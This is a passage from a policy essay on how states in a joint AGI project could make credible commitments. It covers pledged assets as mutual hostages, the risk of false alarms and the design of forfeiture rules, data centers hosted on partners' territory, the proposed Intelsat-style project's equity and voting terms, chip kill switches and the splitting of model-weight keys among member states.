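At 60%, every extra dollar that both sides pledge adds 60 cents to A's expected loss and 60 cents to what A can take. A is sure of B's assets because they are on A's soil, but A's own loss depends on whether B notices and responds. If B were certain to respond, a pledge of $120 billion would be enough even at 50%.

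Mutual hostages do give some protection against wrongful seizure, and Raub calls them an obvious remedy when both parties can misbehave. The hostage worth $90 billion to B was unsafe when B had only $70 billion of cooperation to lose. If B also has assets in A that are worth $50 billion to B, and A is certain to retaliate against them, seizing the hostage would cost B $120 billion, so B leaves it alone. But this protection depends on what B would lose, and B would lose just as much if A could only disable the assets. Letting A use them as well adds no protection and gives A more reason to renege.

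For a given *q*, assets that the other side can destroy or disable but cannot use are better deterrents than assets it can capture. If a data center becomes useless when the host state takes it over, A's temptation stays at $60 billion, and the $100 billion hostage is still enough. But the victim gets no compensation, and a holder with nothing to gain from a forfeiture may be less willing to carry it out.

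### Detection, proof and the will to act

For the pledge to be forfeited, someone must detect the breach in time, and the holder must be convinced that it was a breach and then act. If each step succeeds 85% of the time when the earlier ones have, *q* is only about 0.61.

Slow detection lowers *q* and can also raise *G*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a side that quickly detects a breach of an AI agreement can abandon the agreement too, which makes it harder for the cheater to build a large lead. If faster inspections reduced A's gain from $60 billion to $40 billion, a hostage of $67 billion would be enough even with *q* unchanged. Delay also gives A time to recover its hostage. Patell and Guest warn that a state with powerful AI might take pledged assets back by force. If the holder can destroy them as soon as it notices the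 breach, A has to strike at its victim and at the hostage at the same time, which is harder.

The evidence may also be open to dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check how states use compute. It notes that even after inspectors find a violation, it may be unclear whether the data center's owner or its customer was responsible, or whether a company had its government's backing. The paper suggests requiring data center owners and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would be a sign of complicity. An agreement can also treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a breach. A state could still hide a violation, but it could not stop the process by keeping inspectors out.

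The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a penalty designed to work even if the states imposing it disagreed. Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. The relief worked somewhat like a hostage, since Iran stood to lose it by breaking the deal. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, so the UN Security Council reversed the usual procedure. If any participant reported "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. This "snapback" let any permanent member restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote (Sedehi 2026, *UN Sanctions on Iran*).

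Britain, France and Germany reported Iran on August 28, 2025. A resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The three governments considered the sanctions restored on September 28. Russia, China and Iran called the move void, arguing that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which can take 50 days, and had broken their own promises to help Iran trade. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had earlier used the same procedural argument against Iran.

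The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes snapback as a mechanism "that cannot be blocked". This was true of the trigger, but Russia and China could still obstruct the penalty. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either country can stop it from adding names or acting on violations. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the two vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 Council members voted for it. Individual states can still enforce the sanctions, but states that don't want to enforce them have a legal argument for ignoring them.

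Sanctions need many governments to cooperate, whereas B could cut a data center's power on its own, so the Iranian case probably overstates the difficulty for a hostage with one holder. The case suggests that A, if accused, would accuse B of having broken the agreement first. It also shows that a hostage can lose its value before anyone forfeits it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and imposed heavy sanctions of its own, so Iran had much less relief left to lose when it began to exceed the limits about a year later.

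Even a holder with clear proof of cheating may not want to act on it. Friedman tells the story of John Marshal, a baron in England's 12th-century civil war, who gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage and promised to surrender a castle if no help came within three days. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen had come to like William and spared him. Killing William could no longer win Stephen the castle, although a reputation for carrying out such threats might have stopped John from cheating in the first place.

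B could face the same choice after A reneges. Destroying A's data center would not restore B's share of the project, and it might cut off services that B's own companies use or start a war. Baker and colleagues note that penalties for breaking AI agreements would generally hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would be enough. If A expects B to back down, *q* is low however good the inspectors are.

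If B could use the hostage, B would be more willing to take it, and this can outweigh some extra temptation. If both sides pledge assets that the other cannot use, and *q* is 0.6, each must pledge $100 billion. If the holders could capture 20% of the value, and this raised *q* to 0.9, the necessary pledge would fall to about $86 billion. If they could capture 50%, with *q* still at 0.9, it would rise to $150 billion. Unusable assets therefore have the greatest advantage when the holder would carry out the forfeiture anyway.

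### False alarms

Let *r* be the chance that A loses its hostage even though it kept the agreement, because of a faulty sensor, a forged report or a mistake in its records. Reneging now raises A's chance of losing the hostage only from *r* to *q*, so deterrence requires (*q* − *r*)*H* ≥ *G*. With *r* at 0.1, the hostage must be worth $120 billion, and A loses an average of $12 billion even if it keeps the agreement. With *r* at 0.3, these figures rise to $200 billion and $60 billion.

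Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about courts. Acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both weaken deterrence, because both narrow the gap in expected punishment between people who break the law and people who obey it. Wrongful convictions also discourage people from taking part in useful activities. If A expects to gain $30 billion from joining the project, it will accept the 10% risk of a false alarm but not the 30% risk. Pledging more does not solve this problem, because the honest state's expected loss grows in proportion to the hostage, so the members have to reduce the errors instead.

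A state that fears a false alarm may also become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell report that people often take excessive precautions when a court might wrongly find them at fault. Even if nobody ever takes the hostage, pledging it might lead A to give up military or scientific computing that the agreement allows, because from the outside that computing could look like secret training.

Requiring several holders to agree is one way to reduce false alarms. Baker and colleagues recommend approval by several parties where the same device both checks compliance and punishes violations. But requiring agreement can also make forfeiture less likely after a real breach. Suppose three holders vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of voting for forfeiture if A has reneged and a 5% chance if it has not.

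| Votes needed for forfeiture | Chance after a real breach | Chance without a breach | Smallest hostage that deters A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | $117 billion |
| Two of three | 90% | 0.7% | $68 billion |
| Any one | 99% | 14% | $71 billion |

Two votes out of three is the best rule here. It needs the smallest hostage, and an honest A expects to lose only about $0.5 billion, compared with about $10 billion if any one holder can act. But governments seldom vote independently, so the choice of holders may matter as much as the number of votes. Two holders that are close allies of A may protect it whatever the evidence, and two that are its rivals may agree on a false alarm.

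### Automatic or discretionary forfeiture

The members could avoid votes by making forfeiture automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a device that cuts the power to a country's most important military data centers when it detects that the country has attacked first. Nobody would need the nerve to carry out the threat, which Stephen lacked, and B could not take the hostage simply because it wanted to. *q* would depend only on how reliably the device detects a breach.

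But nobody would be there to notice a mistake either. Patell and Guest warn of "disastrous false positives", and a rival might cause one by faking the signal that triggers the device. They think forging a properly authenticated message may be hard, but tricking a physical sensor into a false detection may be easier. The more A stands to lose, the more certain it will want to be that nobody can fake the signal. Letting officials stop the process, as the Security Council could have done with snapback, would help with false alarms. But if A had a decisive strategic advantage, it might be able to force those officials to stop it.

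Leaving the decision to people allows a more gradual response. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors faced with ambiguous evidence can ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, or demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they can demand that the state turn off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. The other members can also impose a partial penalty, so that a state cannot get away with a major breach by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

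Partial forfeiture also helps deter a second, more serious violation. If A loses its whole hostage for hiding a few hundred chips, it has nothing left to lose by going on to seize the project. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem with kidnappers, who need to face a heavier penalty for killing a victim than for the kidnapping alone. If the holder can take the hostage in parts, such as by shutting down a data center one hall at a time, it can punish the first violation and still threaten to take the rest.

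The members could combine the two approaches by making only reversible steps automatic. An alarm might lock A's pledged chips for 30 days, after which they would unlock unless two of three holders voted to keep them locked or destroy them. If a wrongful lock cost A $3 billion and had a 10% chance of happening, an honest A would expect to lose $0.3 billion, compared with $12 billion if every alarm led to full forfeiture. But A would also learn from the lock that it is under suspicion. If A has compute that the lock does not reach, it can use those 30 days to copy the project's model weights and carry on without the pledged chips.

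## Data centers on partners' territory

A data center makes a natural hostage because it is expensive and its owner cannot move it. If one member of a joint project builds a data center in a partner's country, the partner's police can enter it and the partner's grid operator can cut its power. How far this restrains the owner depends on its share of the project and on how much of the project is in its own country.

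### The terms of the Intelsat-style plan

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out detailed terms for the "Intelsat for AGI", with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In a newsletter version of the same text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to learn how to make AI behave as intended.

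Nine countries would found the project. Five already share intelligence as the Five Eyes: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval.

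The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Countries that stay outside the project but stop training frontier models would share 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by equity, but companies would get none. According to Forethought, votes in the original Intelsat depended on how much each member used the system.

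Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent. Under that draft, if companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would cast 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone.

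The draft also lists enforcement of the agreement as a major decision. The United States could therefore block any penalty against itself, and its partners would have to act without the project's approval.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding states. MacAskill wants half in the United States because this makes the project more attractive to Washington and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. He worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers after creating AGI, but he relies on kill switches and divided model weights to prevent this.

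### What the United States would lose

Suppose the project's data centers are worth $200 billion and each shareholder owns the same percentage of every site. The table shows what happens if the United States reneges and every state then keeps the data centers on its territory.

| | Owns before the break | Holds after the break | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $104 billion | $100 billion | −$4 billion |
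| Eight other founders | $30 billion | $100 billion | +$70 billion |
| Later members, including companies | $46 billion | Nothing | −$46 billion |
| Outside countries with a share | $20 billion | Nothing | −$20 billion |

If the United States reneged, it would lose its $52 billion share of the foreign sites but take over its partners' $48 billion share of the sites at home. Its net loss would be $4 billion, or about 4% of its stake. That would hardly deter a state that stood to gain $60 billion by reneging, as state A did in the earlier example.

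Even the $4 billion loss assumes that the partners are certain to respond. If there is only a 60% chance that they will shut the United States out of the foreign sites, the United States expects to lose about $31 billion there and gain $48 billion at home, for a net gain of about $17 billion. On these assumptions, dividing the hardware discourages reneging only if the chance of a response is above 92%.

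The other founders would gain $70 billion of hardware from a breakdown. A founder that owned 2% of the project and hosted 10% of it would have $20 billion of machines on its territory but own only $4 billion of them. Some partners would therefore have more reason than the United States to seize the hardware they host, although they would also lose their place in an American-led project if they did.

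The United States would lose $60 billion of hardware only if it hosted no more than 22% of the compute. Washington would be unlikely to accept this arrangement, which would also increase the partners' temptation because they would host $156 billion of machines while owning $30 billion. A remedy that could also disable the American half would put the whole $104 billion at risk without moving any data centers.

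### Scale, chip supply and remote access

Hardware prices may understate the loss, because one very large computing system can train models that two separate halves cannot. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If such a run needed all of the project's computing power, the United States could still use its half for a run 1.5 or five times as large as would otherwise happen. It would fall behind the joint project's plans but stay ahead of everyone outside it.

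It could also draw on private compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia and South Korea, two of the proposed founders, have no major publicly known clusters in operation.

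The partners' half would therefore have to come mostly from new construction, and some of it would be late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain and more than five around Tokyo. Most American projects wait one to three years, although waits in parts of Virginia are as long as in Germany. Developers can shorten the wait by generating their own power. If 80% of the pool were in the United States during the early years, reneging would give the United States $56 billion more hardware than it owned.

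Chip supply is a stronger source of pressure. MacAskill suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell them to China instead. He offers these threats as ways to persuade the United States to join, but they could also deter it from leaving. Neither the voting rules nor the location of the data centers would weaken these threats.

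But a supply cut-off works slowly. The chips already in American data centers would keep running, and the United States might need only a few months of sole control to get what it wanted. The partners would also lose their best customer, and the United States could retaliate by withholding chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC is based, would not be a founder. The threat of a cut-off would be most useful against a state that expects to need several more generations of chips.

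The United States would also lose remote access to the foreign sites and any work in progress there. The harm would depend on what the sites are used for. If they mainly answer queries from users in Europe and Asia, the partners' own citizens would suffer first. But if they hold the only copies of important data or host part of a training run, the loss could delay American development by months. The United States could limit this damage by keeping backups at home.

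### What a host state can do

Physical control gives the host several ways to hurt the owner. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares a foreign-controlled data center to an embassy, which the sending state usually guards. Even with guards there, the host can take the site by force, decide which staff and equipment may enter, and monitor the signals that leave it.

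A host government can pressure a data center's owner without using force. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's advice to investors, explains that a data center depends on permits, grid access, water rights and permission to process data, often from several levels of government. Once the owner has built, it is exposed to hold-up. The host could raise taxes, delay the renewal of a permit or ration electricity, and each step would be harder to identify as wrongful seizure than a police raid.

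Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting data centers could give countries considerable influence. They compare this influence to the power of oil exporters and argue that taking even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute offline would probably do real damage. This is plausible while compute is scarce. But enough damage to win a trade dispute might be much too little to stop a state from taking sole control of AGI.

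Another country may also have legal authority over a data center on the host's territory. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). The American government could therefore give orders to an American company that runs a data center in Britain, while British law would still apply to the building.

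*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment is 56%. These figures are approximate because investment is a rough proxy for computing capacity and 53% of the projects have no identified operator.

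If the two governments gave conflicting orders, the British police could control the doors and the power supply, but American staff might have the passwords. Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim gives a state real control only if the state can enforce the claim, which often requires the company's cooperation. An American operator might have to shut a project's partners out of machines on their own soil, much as Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users in June 2026.

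Investment treaties are a further complication. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of at least 2,608 international investment agreements in force, and many let a foreign investor demand compensation if the host takes its property, even indirectly. For example, a tribunal found that Peru had indirectly expropriated the mining company Bear Creek when it responded to protests by revoking a decree that the company's silver mine depended on.

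The usual remedy is money, so a successful claim would not return the data center, but the risk of a claim could still discourage a host from seizing one wrongfully. The same rules could also weaken a justified forfeiture. If the United States reneged and Canada took an American company's data center in response, the company might claim the data center's full value from Canada. The project's treaty would have to exclude such claims.

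### What seizure does not provide

A host that seizes a data center does not necessarily get the shared model. The project may store the weights elsewhere, or keep the keys to an encrypted copy in another country. The host could then run its own models or models that other developers have published, but not the shared one. If the weights were on the machines unencrypted, however, seizing the site could give the host the project's most valuable asset.

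The host would also need people who know how to run the system. AI chips fail often, and Harack and colleagues expect operators to want to replace them quickly. A host under sanctions might run out of spare parts and lose access to software updates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a model in a local data center falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it. A seized site might therefore work well for a few weeks and then deteriorate.

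Chips can also be valuable outside the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A host with a data center of its own could move the portable chips there. The host would also keep the original site's power connection, which could save it years of waiting for a new one.

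The choice of operator and equipment therefore affects how tempting the hostage is to seize. If the owner's staff run the site on equipment that needs the owner's parts, the host can switch it off but do little else with it. If a local company runs the site on standard equipment, the host can use more of what it seizes, so the site is more like a cash pledge.

### Hostages that lose value

Land, buildings and power lines may remain useful for decades, but most of a data center's cost is chips and other computing equipment, and chips age quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading chip cluster of 2028 will cost about seven times as much as the leader of 2025.

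Suppose a state pledges a data center worth $100 billion, of which $80 billion is chips. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year and the rest loses nothing, the hostage is worth $76 billion after one year, $59 billion after two and $47 billion after three. The owner would have to install about $24 billion of new chips every year to keep it at $100 billion. How fast the chips would actually lose value is uncertain. A shortage could slow the decline, and a much better new chip could speed it up.

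A state that planned to renege could prepare by sending its new chips elsewhere. In the example, waiting two years would reduce its loss by $41 billion without any apparent breach. Meanwhile, its gain from reneging might rise as the shared AI improved. The members could set a delivery schedule and treat a missed delivery as a breach, so that the host could respond while the older chips were still worth something.

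Renewal also lets the owner respond to bad behavior by the host. If the host started to restrict access, the owner could withhold the next delivery of chips and let the site become less useful. Like the donors in Schelling's example who pay in installments, the owner would never have to send everything at once. This protection is weaker if the host can buy the same chips from someone else.

### Finding and counting the compute

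A data center on a partner's territory deters its owner from breaking the agreement only if losing it would hurt the owner. The members therefore need to know whether the pledged machines are there and how much compute the owner has elsewhere.

The host can check the first point fairly easily because it can enter the site. Harack and colleagues describe inspections that establish which chips are inside a data center and how they are connected, followed by continuous monitoring. Repairs are a weak point because a technician could replace a genuine part with a tampered one. An inspector might have to watch every repair, and Harack and colleagues think further work should establish how much this would slow the site down.

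Compute outside the project is harder to count. States can learn roughly what others have invested in compute and electricity without permission, for instance through satellite images and intelligence work. Analysts have already used satellite images to follow construction at large sites in Texas and the United Arab Emirates. These images show much less about what the chips are doing, or about small clusters inside ordinary buildings. Public records also leave out a lot, so many operators in Richardson and colleagues' data are unidentified.

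Secret training is harder when it requires a large cluster. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 100,000 of them would take roughly 290 days to reach the plan's limit of 10²⁷ calculations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take almost eight years. But Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will sharply reduce the compute they need. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters, and the limit would have to be lower.

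Armed forces are unlikely to reveal where all their computers are. One idea in the Oxford report is to put chips in a standard shipping container, let inspectors examine them, seal the container and let its owner move it to a secret location. Sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back. Harack and colleagues call this highly speculative, partly because vibrations or electromagnetic signals in the sensor data might reveal the location. If it worked, partners could count a state's military compute without learning where to attack it.

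The report also proposes data centers in neutral countries. Both sides would inspect the equipment and guard the site, and normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. They would use these sites mainly to check compliance with an agreement, but could also train and run AI models there. Harack and colleagues point out that the sites would then serve as a credible commitment, because a state that left the agreement could not take all its compute with it.

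One proposal is for states to move compute to neutral territory in small, matched steps. If two states each moved 5% of their compute every six months, each would have 30% there after three years, and neither would ever be more than one step ahead. The United States would not host its partner's machines, so it could not take them to make up for its own loss, as it could under the Intelsat-style plan.

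However, the neutral host would then hold the hostage. Harack and colleagues expect a host to gain little power from a site that only checks compliance, and suggest using several countries to reduce the risk further. A country that hosted 30% of two great powers' compute would have much more leverage. Harack and colleagues also caution that a compliance-checking site would need protection from attackers against whom no robust defense is publicly known.

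### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

European states already pay jointly for large computing sites through EuroHPC, the EU's initiative for supercomputing and AI infrastructure. Its latest project is to support seven "gigafactories", data centers for training AI models. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that four would have 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000. For comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in December 2025.

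BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that €10 billion in public funding is on offer, but much of it is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Stan also notes that the chips will still be American.

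The form of payment affects a data center's value as a hostage more than the amount does. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private companies finance construction, while the EU and its member states only promise to buy computing time once a site works. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

Governments that pay on delivery have little to lose if a host keeps a data center for itself, because they can stop buying, but the builders risk losing much more. A joint AI project could use the same arrangement to protect members without data centers by letting them pay for access monthly instead of contributing all their money at the start. This would not protect members that had since closed their own AI programs and had nowhere else to buy access.

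The tender requires that the sites be in the EU, that a company under EU control coordinate each one, and that the core technical work take place in the EU. But large foreign customers, including American cloud companies, may run their own services on the capacity they rent. Open Future worries that the gigafactories may depend on these companies for income. A host with full physical control of a site could then still be reluctant to offend an American customer whose payments kept the site running.

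No gigafactory has yet tested these terms. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived by late October and that Brussels moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, 2026. Even a successful program would be an easy test of shared data centers as credible commitments, because EU members share a court that can fine them and none of them is giving up a frontier AI program in exchange for access.

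### American chips in the Gulf

The arrangement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates looks more like an exchange of hostages. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build with American partners. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is expected to cost $30 billion.

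Each country thus has assets that the other could harm. The United States could freeze Emirati investments on its soil, and the UAE could interfere with American companies that rely on the campus. But the chips that G42 buys for itself are Emirati property on Emirati soil, so they do not secure any Emirati promise. If the UAE renews its ties with China, the United States cannot take the chips back and can only refuse to send more.

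For about a year, Washington used its control over chip exports to influence the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department approved exports slowly, and reportedly only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. In November 2025 the department authorized 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with security and reporting conditions. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. The UAE had a reason to behave well after each approval because it still needed the next one.

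On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on such exports to the UAE. Just Security finds no new Emirati security commitments in return. It also notes that the change removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, because those limits were conditions of the export licenses. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. That would give Washington legal leverage over the operator, though the UAE would still physically control the site.

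A future American government could restore the restrictions, so the UAE still has something to lose, although it could buy a large stock of chips first. The episode shows that the holder of a hostage can give it up for reasons unrelated to the original agreement. The United States was fighting a war with Iran with the UAE's close support. Just Security also points to financial ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner. Partners that rely on one government to withhold chips from a cheater likewise cannot be sure that it will.

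### The security costs of building abroad

The war showed that data centers have another weakness as hostages, because someone outside the agreement can destroy them. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Just Security reports that missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, and Amazon's regional services were still disrupted in September. If the owner had pledged these sites in a joint project, it would have lost part of its hostage without reneging, and its partners would have lost part of their protection.

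The Straits Times reports that the UAE now plans to spread most of its campus across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and missile and drone interceptors. These measures would make the sites safer from Iran, but they would do little for an owner who fears the UAE itself, which would still control the roads, the electricity and the guards.

Protection also costs money. Just Security estimates that a data center in the UAE would probably be less profitable than one in the United States with a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance equal to 0.5% of the investment. Before the war, the UAE was one of the most attractive places to build. Most of the proposed founders of the Intelsat-style project are much safer from missiles, but construction delays would still be expensive there.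 Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million, or more than 5% of its lifetime value.

Theft is a more general danger. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, disloyal employees and other attackers who might copy model weights, sabotage equipment or secretly alter an AI system. Local law may also let a host government demand data from the operator, and even close allies have their own intelligence interests. A project with sites in nine countries would have to trust the security of all nine, because a thief needs only one readable copy of the weights.

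These risks come partly from the same access that makes a data center useful as a hostage. A host that can enter the building, control the staff and watch the network is well placed both to punish a breach and to spy. Brookings therefore asks which kinds of work can safely go to which countries. Inference with older models is an obvious candidate because a leak would do less harm and the machines would be close to their users. But the owner would also lose little by giving up such a site. To deter a state from seizing the project, its partners would want to host the newest chips and the most important training runs, which that state's security agencies would be most determined to keep at home.

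## Kill switches and divided model weights

Under the Intelsat-style plan, half of the project's compute would be in the United States, where the partners could not send police or cut the power. Forethought proposes technical controls to give them leverage over it. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. If technically feasible, the members would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed.

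Each measure covers a gap in the other. The kill switches would not work on chips owned by private American companies, so the United States could run the model on those chips if it had a readable copy of the weights. Dividing the weights would not stop the United States from seizing the project's chips and training a new model on them.

### How a kill switch could work

The simplest kill switch cuts a data center's power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could probably confirm such a shutdown from the site's power draw, knowledge of its backup generators, and perhaps thermal images. Any other important computing in the building would stop too, so the project would want to house its AI chips separately. But to cut the power to a data center in Virginia, a foreign government would depend on American staff, or on equipment that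 American officials could disconnect.

A better design stops the chips unless the partners keep giving permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building such a "deadman's switch" into each chip, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Thousands of small circuits would each control a simple but essential part of the chip's work. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the chip's authorizer, who returns a signed license valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to its usage allowance, which shrinks with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part and the chip no longer works. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

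The partners could then shut down the American sites by declining to renew the licenses. A 30-day license could let a state that reneges keep operating for up to 30 days. With a one-day license, the partners could respond quickly, but a broken communications link or a slow cabinet meeting could stop the whole project by accident.

### What each side would lose

A kill switch can make a good hostage because using it can impose a large loss on the poster and bring the holder little gain. In the earlier example of $200 billion of data centers, the United States would lose only $4 billion of hardware by reneging, but it would lose its entire $104 billion stake if the other founders could permanently disable every site. The partners would gain no machines by using the switches and would lose the services the sites gave them. Unless they were also rivals of the United States, they would have little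 reason to shut the sites down on a pretext.

The partners still have to use the switches. If they do nothing, the United States keeps its own stake and gains the $48 billion of machines that others own on its territory. Suppose sole control is worth another $60 billion to it, whatever the partners do. The switches then deter it only if the chance of a complete shutdown is at least 71%.

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept such switches and describes a milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own, at any time, if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the partners will certainly respond, that every shareholder owns the same percentage of each site, and that the chips account for a site's whole value.

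| Who can disable what | Change in American hardware if the United States reneges |
|---|---|
| Nobody can disable anything | −$4 billion |
| Each founder can destroy its own chips | −$19 billion |
| Every shareholder can destroy its own chips | −$52 billion |
| The other founders can disable every site | −$104 billion |

The milder version puts no American chips at risk and works by leaving less for the United States to capture. It also protects the United States, which could destroy its own chips abroad if the other founders tried to keep them. Their gain from a breakdown would then fall from $70 billion to $18 billion.

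### Dividing a key among nine members

Model weights are a very large file, so it is easier to encrypt the file and divide the key than to divide the file itself. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The method is easiest to see when any two members can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The person dividing it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first member receives the point at *x* = 1, where *y* is 10, the second receives the point at *x* = 2, where *y* is 13, and so on. Two members can draw the line through their points and follow it back to *x* = 0, where they find 7. One member has only one point, and a line through it could lead back to any number.

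If six members are needed, the line becomes a curve:

*y* = *s* + *a₁x* + *a₂x*² + *a₃x*³ + *a₄x*⁴ + *a₅x*⁵

Here *s* is the key and the five *a*'s are random numbers. The curve has six unknowns, so any six points determine it. Any five points fit a curve for every possible key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which each of those keys remains equally likely, so five members who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

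With nine members, 84 different groups of six could rebuild the key. The project could lose three shares to fire, theft or a member's departure and still recover the weights. If it lost four, the encrypted weights would be useless to everyone.

A single share is also useless to its holder, which makes it safe to hand out. But six partners acting together can use their shares, so the divided key is a hostage that a large enough coalition can exploit.

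### Who can unlock and who can block

The six-of-nine rule counts each state equally, but the project's ordinary votes are weighted by equity, and the United States would hold 52% of it. The choice of threshold therefore shifts a lot of power.

| Members needed to unlock | Partners the United States needs to unlock | Partners the United States needs to block | Can the other eight unlock without it? |
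|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Four | Four | Yes, if any five agree |
| Six | Five | Three | Yes, if any six agree |
| Eight | Seven | One | Only if all eight agree |
| Nine | Eight | None | No |

With a threshold of six, the United States could not use the encrypted weights on its own, but six of its partners could use them without it. Those six would also have half of the project's compute on their own territory. A threshold of nine would protect the United States completely by giving it a veto, but New Zealand would have the same veto.

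The members could avoid this choice by giving the United States extra shares. Suppose it holds four shares, each of the other eight founders holds one, and nine of the twelve shares are needed to unlock the weights. The United States still needs five partners, and any four can still block it. But the other eight founders hold only eight shares, so they cannot unlock the weights without the United States.

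Washington would probably insist on a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a similar vote, on changes to rules built into every AI chip. A major state that could not block a change might fear that the others would slow down the type of chip it mainly uses, or force it to share its technology, so it would have a strong incentive to negotiate a veto. The report adds that states might accept a rule without vetoes if they were unsure which of them it would one day restrain. The United States is unlikely to be unsure, because it has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

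### Threats to shut the project down

Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the kill switches alone. If one could, each founder could threaten to stop the whole project unless it got its way. The eight smaller founders would own stakes averaging $3.75 billion, but any of them could disable the entire $200 billion project. The others might doubt the threat and refuse to give in, since the founder making it would lose its own access too. But a government that already felt cheated might see little to lose by carrying it out. An outside power that wanted to stop the project would also need to coerce only one of the nine founders.

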